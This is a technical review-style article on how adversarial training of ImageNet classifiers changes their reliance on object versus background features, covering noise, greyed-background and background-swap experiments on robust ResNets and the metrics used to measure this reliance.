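# Adversarial training and the use of object and background features in image classifiers

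## Adversarial training and the two parts of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "container ship" or "golden retriever". Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture rarely alter its answer. Researchers developed it as a defence against attack, but it also changes which patterns in a picture the classifier uses. Researchers disagree about whether it makes the classifier depend more on the object in the picture or more on what surrounds it. Most of the evidence comes from neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

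### Adversarial examples and the training that uses them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a typical case from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a network called Inception-v3 correctly classifies a photograph of a pig, but labels it an "airliner" after the researchers add a pattern too faint to see. Random speckle of the same strength would rarely do this. To find the pattern, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability) with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction to change each one to increase the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, the version that needs the least computation,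 which takes a single step in that direction.

Ordinary training looks for network parameters that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst nearby version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

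Here x is an image, y is its label, and D is the distribution they both come from. The network has parameters θ and loss L. The attacker changes the image by δ, and the attack budget ε is the largest change allowed. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual method approximates it with projected gradient descent:

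1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move the pixel values a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the nearest permitted image, then return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the network trains on the altered image with the original label, and the attack starts again on the next batch. The attack could get stuck on an altered image that is far from the worst case, which would make the network seem more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. A much worse image could still exist nearby, but gradient-based attacks seem unlikely to find it.

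### What a budget allows

The budget is commonly measured in one of two ways, which permit rather different attacks. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 budget caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, has 150,528 values (three colours per pixel), each between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift every value by about 0.031. If all of them shift by the full amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.031 times the square root of 150,528, or roughly 12.2. An ℓ2 budget of 3 is much tighter if the attacker spreads the change evenly, since each value can then move by only about 2/255. If the attacker instead concentrates the change evenly on a tenth of the image, each value there can move by about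 6/255. An ℓ∞ attacker gains nothing by concentrating the change, because the limit on each value stays the same.

So budgets of 3 and 8/255 don't allow equally strong attacks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the square-root factor to make the two kinds of budget comparable, which most of the older experiments don't do. The freedom to concentrate changes in one part of the image also matters, because an object may fill only a small part of it.

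### Object, context, texture and spurious features

A feature, in the broadest sense, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Each coordinate of a layer's output, called a unit, is therefore a feature, though it need not match anything a person would name. The units that matter most here are in the last layer before the classification. The network scores each class by taking a weighted sum of these units.

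The foreground consists of the pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the context is the rest of the image. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, separated the two by paying workers to outline the object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs.

A second distinction concerns meaning rather than location. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as ones that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. They showed workers what activated a given unit and asked whether it was the main object, a separate object or the background. They classed the feature as spurious if the answer was a separate object or the background. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid", even though they are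 not part of the background.

Texture is a third idea again. It means a repeated fine pattern, and an object has texture just as its surroundings do. A photograph of a container ship beside a quay shows how the terms come apart:

| Pattern in the picture | Where it lies | Texture or shape | Core or spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the hull | Foreground | Shape | Core |
| Ribbed steel of the containers | Foreground | Texture | Core |
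| Ripples on the water | Context | Texture | Spurious |
| Crane on the quay | Context, but a second object | Shape | Spurious |
| Grey sky | Context | Texture | Spurious only if it occurs more with ships than with other classes |

A classifier that stopped using texture would lose both the ripples in the water and the steel of the ship, so this change alone wouldn't show whether it now depended more on the ship. Water is a useful clue because most photographs of ships contain some, but it fails when the ship is in dry dock. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that models use water and coasts to classify ships.

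### The shared set of robust ResNets

Training an ImageNet classifier adversarially takes several times as much computation as training it normally, because each step includes an attack. Most researchers therefore study networks that someone else has trained, and a large part of the evidence on objects and backgrounds comes from one public set of networks that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. They built it to study transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. The core of the set consists of ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, each trained at many budgets. Every model was trained for 90 passes through ImageNet, and the robust models were trained with three attack steps per image.

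Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right, falls as the budget grows. For ResNet50 the figures run as follows:

| Training | Budget (ε) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 75.80% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 73.16% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 70.43% |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 62.83% |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 56.13% |
| ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 72.05% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 63.86% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 54.53% |

The two models that researchers might most naturally pick as "robust", at ε = 3 and 8/255, are 13 and 21 points less accurate than the standard model on unaltered images, which complicates every comparison. Suppose that a new background lowers the accuracy of the standard model and the 8/255 model by ten points each. The two models seem equally dependent on backgrounds when the loss is measured in points, but the standard model has lost 13% of its correct answers and the robust one 18%. A weaker model may also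 fail on altered images because it was close to failing on the originals. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, address this in part of their work by dividing accuracy on altered or unusual images by accuracy on ordinary ones. This helps, but it doesn't remove the other differences between a stronger and a weaker model.

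Newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models, published up to 2024 and trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, with standard models of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, though in the best case the robust model was 0.39 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. The ten most robust models averaged 77.9% accuracy, which is higher than the standard ResNet50 of 2020 but 4.6 points below the median standard model trained without extra data.

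### Two expectations

One line of thought predicts that adversarial training should turn a classifier towards the object. It starts from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they use real but fragile patterns in the data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has done the worst possible:

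$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to x. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since either kind lowers the loss. Adversarial training does, because an attacker can change x so that a non-robust feature counts against the correct label. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

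Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard model assigned it to another class chosen at random, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new classifier trained on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that a classifier relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%. The invisible changes must have carried information that also helps classify unaltered images.

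In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features a robust model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they rebuilt the images using a standard model instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness.

I would not read this as a complete theory of adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other sources too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights rather than any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, because if they were, one should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

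These experiments do not show where in the image the fragile features lie. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which merely correlates with it. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from focusing too much on style, and observe that their remedy closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) says that a network that learns to recognise dogs also learns background features, such as the grass they stand on, and that these features may make it vulnerable. If so, a robust model should rely much less on the background while still using the object.

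The argument is weakest where it infers that fragile features are not part of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small but informative parts of the object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Losing these features would make a classifier depend less on the object.

The features that survive adversarial training may not be the ones a person would use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 generated images on which pairs of classifiers, drawn from four robust ImageNet models, disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two answers, and each classifier matched the human choices about half the time. Exactly one model of each pair must agree with any given choice, so this figure is weak evidence of how closely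 robust models match people, but it does show that none of the four matched them reliably more often than the others. A better comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The rival expectation is that a robust model relies on whichever features survive the attack, whether they are in the object or the background. In the ship example, if a classifier uses only the hull, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can use all of it there. If the classifier also uses the water, the attacker has to divide the budget and can alter each part less. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi present this argument as a game. The water is normally the worse clue, but it becomes worth using once the hull is under attack, and at equilibrium the model uses both. This reason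 disappears with an ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker can alter the water without altering the hull any less. The water then helps only if disguising it takes a larger change than disguising the hull, which is conceivable for a large area of blue.

The first expectation was the common one until 2022, which is why Moayeri, Pope and colleagues called it "somewhat surprising" that their robust ResNets were more sensitive to backgrounds than standard ones. But the two expectations are not strict opposites. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi point out that the spurious features in their account may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed for vulnerability. Adversarial training could remove invisible cues in the water while making the classifier rely more on the visible presence of water. A single score for background reliance would then show only the net effect.

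## Experiments that add noise to the object or to the background

To find out which part of a photograph a classifier depends on, researchers can add noise to one part and count the new mistakes. If a model doesn't use the water around a ship, noise on the water should not make it less accurate. Three studies from 2022 applied this test to robust ResNets. Each found that adversarial training made the models less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings, at least for some perturbation budgets. Mazda Moayeri and Soheil Feizi, of the University of Maryland, worked on all three studies, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

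### RIVAL10 and its noise test

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues called their outlined photographs RIVAL10. The dataset has 26,484 images from 20 ImageNet classes, merged in pairs into ten broader ones. For example, ocean liners and container vessels become "ship", and gazelles and impalas become "deer". The workers also outlined parts and attributes, such as beaks and wheels. Their outlines are good but not exact. On control images for which the researchers already had a correct outline, the average overlap between the workers' outlines and the correct ones was 0.745, where 1 is a perfect match.

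The networks came with a final layer for 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced it with a linear layer for the ten classes in the experiment and trained only that layer, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This narrows the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust models. For ResNet50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the gap falls from 13 points to about five (99.1% against 93.8%), though the robust model still makes about seven times as many errors. Most of the test images were also in the networks' training data. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so at most 1,000 of the roughly 5,300 test images can have come from outside its training set.

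For an image x, let the mask m equal 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let n be a grid of independent random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The two noisy versions of the image are

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n\odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n\odot(1-m))$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and "clip" pulls any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used seven evenly spaced noise levels, from σ = 30/255 to σ = 210/255, and drew fresh noise ten times per image at each level. That makes about 350,000 trials for each model.

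This noise is much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. At the lowest level, noise over a whole 224 × 224 image would have an ℓ2 norm of roughly 46, against a training budget of 3. Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, but robustness within the budget doesn't guarantee robustness to changes this large. At the highest level, clipping sets more than half of the values in a mid-grey area to 0 or 1, so the test comes close to replacing the region with random colours.

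### Relative foreground sensitivity

The raw gap between the two accuracies is a poor basis for comparing models. A model that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy wherever the noise falls, and its gap will be small even if it looks only at the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest one that is possible at the model's average accuracy under noise. They call the result relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS:

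$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{bg}+a_{fg}}{2}$$

Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background and a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 under background noise and 0.60 under foreground noise, for an average of 0.70. Two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 0.60, because the higher one cannot exceed 1.00 and the lower one would then be 0.40. The actual gap is 0.20, so the RFS is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. A second model scores 0.55 and 0.35, for an average of 0.45. Its largest possible gap is 0.90, because the lower accuracy cannot fall below zero, so its RFS is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. Both models are 20 percentage points less accurate under foreground noise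 than under background noise, but the first has a higher RFS because its largest possible gap is smaller.

Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group in the study, well below standard ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without class labels to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, had the second lowest. On average, the models were still more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, so a low RFS does not necessarily mean that a model depends mainly on the background.

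The results also depended a good deal on the kind of object. The researchers computed RFS for single images as well, replacing accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For many pictures of ships and birds, background noise did more harm than noise on the object across several kinds of model. An average over ten classes therefore depends on the choice of classes. Saliency maps of the same models differed little on average between groups, despite the large differences in RFS.

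Noise of equal strength per pixel disturbs a larger region more in total, which could bias the test. If the object fills a fifth of the picture, noise on the background has twice the ℓ2 norm of noise on the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues repeated the test with noise of a fixed ℓ2 norm, at eight levels from 25 to 200, and found nearly identical trends. Region size is therefore unlikely to explain the low score of robust ResNets.

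ResNet18 and ResNet50 models adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1 or ε = 3 had much lower RFS than models with standard training. The choice between the two budgets made little difference.

### Greyed-out backgrounds

Noise leaves some of the background visible. In a second test, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues replaced the whole background with a uniform grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. Vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and let every patch influence every other, lost little accuracy.

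This is consistent with the noise result, because a model that relies on context should do worse without it. However, replacing the background with flat grey also makes the image unlike any ordinary photograph. The researchers trained a new final layer on the greyed images, which should have let the classifier adjust to the missing context, but only the transformers then reached high accuracy. The grey area may therefore have disturbed how ResNets process the object itself.

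There is good evidence for such disturbance in general. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a standard ResNet50. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the model's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture and were often classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. Filling the patches with the average ImageNet colour, or with a random colour for each pixel, gave similar results. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

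They repeated the experiment on a robust ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the results followed the same pattern as those for the standard network. This makes the greyed-background test hard to interpret for robust models too. It doesn't show whether grey disturbs robust ResNets more than standard ones, because the comparison in that experiment was with a transformer.

The results in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) give some idea of how large the effect can be. Their method, layer masking, hides a region at every layer of the network, so that the network processes only the visible part and fills in the edges from neighbouring values. They hid increasing amounts of each image from a standard ResNet50 and averaged its accuracy over the whole range. With random square patches, average accuracy was 24% when the patches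 were painted grey and 58% with layer masking, although both methods hid the same content. With irregular pieces that follow the contours in the image, it was 42% with grey and 54% with layer masking. A greyed background is usually one or a few large areas, so the smaller difference, which is still 12 points, is probably the better guide.

Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the labelled object with grey or black and found that its outline alone, such as a hole in the shape of sunglasses, could help a ResNet50 guess the class. A grey background also makes the object's outline unusually crisp, which should help any model that recognises objects by their outlines. The crisp outline is therefore a poor explanation for the large losses of robust ResNets.

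### Core features in 1,000 classes

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the noise test to all of ImageNet. They expanded Salient ImageNet into Salient ImageNet-1M, which has more than a million masks. They tested 42 pretrained models, without adding new final layers, on 226,946 images. By comparison, RIVAL10 has about 5,300 test images, and the earlier RIVAL10 study covered 17 models in its main comparison.

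The masks come from a robust ResNet50. For each class, the researchers took the five units that contributed most to the network's prediction. If workers judged a unit to be core, the area where it was active became a core mask. The researchers merged all the core masks for an image and widened the merged mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, because the raw masks often missed part of the object. Then they added noise (σ = 0.25) either inside or outside this region.

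Relative core sensitivity (RCS) uses the RFS formula but replaces a_bg with accuracy under noise outside the core region, and a_fg with accuracy under noise on the core region. These regions only roughly match the background and the object, because the mask can leave out parts of the object that none of the five units responds to, and the widened mask can include some background.

A standard model can depend heavily on the background. For the loggerhead, a sea turtle, workers marked one unit as responding to the background. In the 65 loggerhead images that activated this unit most, adding noise to the area it responded to cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 from 97% to 23%.

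Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The figures for the individual models are more informative than the average. All the robust models here had ℓ2 training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise outside the core | Accuracy, noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard | 85.4% | 78.7% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
| ResNet18, ε = 1 | 86.4% | 75.4% | 39.1% | 0.42 |
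| ResNet18, ε = 3 | 80.8% | 72.8% | 48.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet50, standard | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet50, ε = 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| ResNet50, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |

The drop comes entirely from the two models with ε = 3. The models with ε = 1 average 0.45, as high as the average of the two standard models.

The models with ε = 3 also have lower clean accuracy, and the formula doesn't correct for this. For example, two models might ignore the background completely, so that noise there doesn't lower their accuracy. With noise on the object, one drops from a clean accuracy of 95% to 55%, and the other from 80% to 40%. Both lose 40 points, but the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.50. The score is calculated as if accuracy under background noise could have reached 100%, which is unlikely for a model with a clean accuracy of 80%.

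The published figures allow a rough correction. For each kind of noise, one can measure the drop from the model's own clean accuracy instead of from 100%, then divide the difference between the two drops by their sum. For ResNet50, this gives 0.63 for the standard model and 0.67 for the one with ε = 3, so the apparent shift away from the core disappears. For ResNet18, the score still falls, from 0.69 to 0.61. The RCS result for these six models is therefore much weaker than it appears from the headline averages. This problem affects RIVAL10 less, because clean accuracies there are closer together and nearer to 100%.

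Another concern is that the masks were chosen using a robust model. They cover what a robust ResNet50 responds to, so noise inside them should affect robust models especially strongly and raise their RCS. A standard model may use parts of the object outside the mask, and noise there would lower its RCS. The test images are also those that activated the robust model's units most strongly. If these choices distort the comparison, they probably make robust models seem to rely on the object more than they do, which would work against the finding.

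### The 20-model follow-up

The first two studies covered only a few robust ResNets, all with ℓ2 training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested 20 of the models that Salman and colleagues had released publicly. These included one ResNet18 and one ResNet50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered RFS. ℓ2 training also lowered RCS, but ℓ∞ training did not do so consistently. This difference between the norms is expected from the argument about divided attack budgets. The researchers conjecture that RFS still fell under ℓ∞ training because a background cue is harder to disguise when there are only ten classes, most of which have very different backgrounds.

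Each ℓ∞ model has roughly the same clean accuracy as the ℓ2 model at the corresponding step in budget. If low clean accuracy alone lowered RCS, then RCS should have fallen as consistently in the ℓ∞ models as it did in the ℓ2 models. So the two kinds of training probably do affect RCS differently, even if clean accuracy exaggerates the difference.

Under ℓ2 training, both scores fell as the budget grew. This seems to contradict the first study's finding that the budget hardly affected RFS, but that study compared only two budgets, 1 and 3. The follow-up tested budgets from 0.25 to 5, and a trend across that range can easily be hard to see between two points in the middle. The follow-up also trained the new final layer for 20 passes through the data, compared with ten in the first study. The follow-up is the better evidence on how RFS depends on the budget.

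RCS barely changes between standard training and ε = 1, then drops sharply at ε = 3. If much of the effect appears only at high values of ε, two people who each test "a robust ResNet50" could reach opposite conclusions because their models were trained at different values.

The pattern extends beyond the two original architectures. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found lower RFS in robust versions of Wide ResNet50, a broader network, with a less consistent fall in RCS. They also compared one ℓ2 model, at ε = 3, with a standard model for each of five other convolutional architectures, and the results agreed with those for ResNets. However, the RCS formula is least reliable when two models differ greatly in clean accuracy, as some of these pairs do. The standard ShuffleNet, a small network meant for phones, scores 64.3% on ImageNet, while its robust counterpart scores 43.3%.

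### Two scores that measure different things

RFS and RCS use the same formula but are measured on different tasks, and context is more useful for classification in RIVAL10 than in ImageNet. With RIVAL10's ten broad classes, a model has to distinguish a container ship from frogs, trucks and deer, and water is nearly enough for that. Among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, water also surrounds ocean liners, speedboats, sharks and sea turtles, so it is a much weaker cue to the label.

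The new final layer also affects RFS, because it can give weight to units that the original classifier hardly used for the class in question. RFS therefore describes what a new linear layer takes from the frozen units. Singla and colleagues consider their own test stronger for this reason, and point out that a coarser task may also let a classifier discard core features it would otherwise need. RCS is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a downloaded ImageNet model behaves, and RFS to someone who reuses a robust network for a smaller task.

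The two scores also give different results for transformers. On ImageNet, transformers had an average RCS of 0.23, against 0.41 for convolutional networks, and Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. On RIVAL10, the RFS of transformers rose with the noise level and was high at the strongest levels, while the RFS of ResNets stayed roughly flat. The amount of noise may explain part of the difference. The RCS test used a single noise level, 0.25, which is close to the second-lowest of the seven levels used on RIVAL10. At low levels, some transformers scored below ResNets on RIVAL10 as well.

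The RCS formula accounts for some of the rest. Swin-S, a transformer, lost 0.5 points of accuracy from noise outside the core region and 4.4 from noise on it, while the standard ResNet50 lost 7.8 and 34.6. Core noise reduced accuracy about nine times as much as noise elsewhere for Swin-S and only four or five times as much for the ResNet, yet Swin-S has the lower RCS, 0.22 against 0.46. This makes RCS unreliable for comparing very different architectures. Comparisons between a standard and a robust ResNet of the same size are safer, provided their clean accuracies are similar.

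### Tolerance of noise and reliance on a region

If adversarial training simply made a model more tolerant of noise everywhere, both accuracies would rise and the raw gap would shrink. Dividing by the largest possible gap corrects well for this, but it cannot correct for tolerance that differs between the two regions.

Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that noise and blur leave much of a region's information in place, so a model that is robust to them may show little sensitivity to the region and still depend on it heavily. Suppose that a standard model recognises a ship by the fine ribbing on its containers and a robust model recognises it by the outline of the hull. Moderate noise on the ship destroys the ribbing but leaves the outline visible. The robust model then loses less accuracy and has a lower RFS, although it depends on the ship as much as the standard model does. A low RFS can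 therefore mean either that a model makes more use of the background or that it uses object features that withstand noise better.

The measurements on ImageNet fit the second reading at least in part. Noise on the core region lowered the accuracy of the standard ResNet50 by 34.6 points and that of the robust one (ε = 3) by 25.7. Noise outside the core lowered their accuracy by 7.8 and 5.1 points, respectively. Because the robust model was less sensitive to noise in both places, these results do not show an absolute increase in its use of the surroundings.

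Training can also change noise tolerance directly. Singla and colleagues trained new ResNet50s with noise outside the core region in some batches and clean images in the rest. Average accuracy under that kind of noise rose from 52% to 59%, though results varied widely across four runs. They wanted to make the model rely on core features, and the training may have done so. But a model could also improve by learning to ignore the surroundings only when they are noisy.

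Noise also takes images outside the distribution that the network was trained on. Some models in the RCS test became more accurate when the researchers added noise outside the core, including EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, which gained four points. The noise might have hidden misleading context, but a change in accuracy evidently reflects more than the loss of useful information.

Sharpness is a further complication, because photographers often leave the background out of focus. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) looked for the small image changes to which two networks differ most in sensitivity. When it compared AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a ResNet50, the change that affected AlexNet more was slightly concentrated on the object. Blurring the background strengthened this pattern. Blurring the object instead made AlexNet's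 change less concentrated there and the ResNet50's change more concentrated there. The apparent difference between object and background was therefore probably in large part a difference between sharp and blurred areas. The same could apply when noise is added to one region, because noise introduces fine detail to a smooth, blurred background that had none, while a sharp object already has plenty. None of the three studies of robust models matched the two regions for sharpness.

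*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) estimates how much the background contributes to a classifier's prediction by filling the object with Gaussian noise and measuring how confident the classifier remains in the correct class. This estimate guides an adversarial training method called HICAT. The estimate comes from a separate ResNet18, though, and the robust model being trained may use the background differently.

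Transformers allow a cleaner test of background dependence than convolutional networks do. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still lists added noise among the ways to approximate a missing region for convolutional networks, which cannot skip one. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so researchers can leave out the patches that show the background. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoids missingness bias. Comparing standard and adversarially trained transformers with the background patches removed would show how much each depends on context, without adding noise or grey fill to the image.

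## Experiments that replace the background

Noise and grey fill produce unnatural images, so a drop in accuracy may only show that the network handles unfamiliar input badly. A more natural test keeps the object and replaces the background with another real one. A classifier that depends on the background should be less accurate on a ship in a meadow than on a ship on a different stretch of water. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi ran this test on the 20 robust ResNets from their noise experiments, and two other groups later repeated it on robust models with backgrounds from image generators.

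### How ImageNet-9 separates the object from its surroundings

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. The researchers cut out the objects with GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then recombined objects and backgrounds in several ways. These are the four most useful versions, with the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

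| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2% |
| MIXED-SAME | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | 82.3% |
| MIXED-RAND | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 76.3% |
| ONLY-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged | 17.8% |

The Background Gap is accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus accuracy on MIXED-RAND, which is 6.0 points here. MIXED-SAME serves as the control because both versions have rough edges where the object was pasted in, and both can contain traces of the old background around it. They differ only in whether the new background suits the class. The control matters because this ResNet50 already loses 13.9 points between the original photographs and MIXED-SAME, where the background still suits the class. Comparing MIXED-RAND with the original photographs would put the effect at 19.9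 points, more than three times the Background Gap.

Replacing the background with one from a random class removes a helpful clue and usually adds a wrong one. ONLY-BG-T measures how much the background helps by itself. The ResNet50 in the table gets 17.8% on it, not far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. A ResNet50 that Xiao and colleagues trained directly on the nine classes gets 43.6%, and its Background Gap is also larger, at 14.3 points. They could not fully explain this difference. Training on 144 narrower classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images hardly reduced it.

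The background-only images still contain some information about the object, because the covered rectangle shows its size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds reached about 23% accuracy on these images.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The Background Gap can be reported in points or as a share of the correct answers that were there to lose. If a_same and a_rand are a model's accuracies on the two mixed versions, then

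$$G_{abs} = a_{same} - a_{rand}, \qquad G_{rel} = \frac{a_{same} - a_{rand}}{a_{same}}$$

Suppose a standard model scores 85% on MIXED-SAME and 77% on MIXED-RAND, while a robust model scores 60% and 53%. The robust model has a smaller absolute gap (7 points versus 8) but a larger relative gap, because its drop is 11.7% of its MIXED-SAME accuracy, compared with 9.4% for the standard model.

The absolute gap makes weak models look better than they are, since they have less accuracy to lose. The relative gap can err in the other direction, because a weak model is often close to failing even on the original images.

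In the figures from Xiao and colleagues, more accurate standard models generally had smaller relative gaps. MobileNetV3, a small network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, has a relative gap of 19.5%, while the ResNet50, with 77.6% accuracy, has one of 7.3%. One would therefore expect a robust model to have a larger gap than its standard counterpart simply because it is less accurate. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap, though, since EfficientNet-B0 is almost exactly as accurate as the ResNet50 and has a relative gap of 14.9%.

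### Robust ResNets on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce the Background Gap with adversarial training and reported that it did not help. This was a minor result in an appendix, but it came from a different group, two years before the noise experiments.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested the 20 robust ResNets without retraining them, converting each network's answer from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of the nine. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger absolute gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The gaps grew almost steadily with the attack budget, and the relative gaps rose more sharply. A ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its correct answers when the background came from a random class, while the standard ResNet50 lost 9.7%.

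Low accuracy may explain some of this. The ResNet50 with ε = 5 gets only 56.1% on ImageNet, and its relative gap is about the same as that of the standard MobileNetV3. The two standard ResNet50s in these studies have relative gaps of 7.3% and 9.7%, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. With 4,050 test images, chance alone could move a gap by about a point.

The ℓ∞ models exceeded the standard gap only half the time, even though they are about as inaccurate as the ℓ2 models, so low accuracy does not explain the difference between the norms. This is probably the more informative result, and it is consistent with the argument about divided attack budgets.

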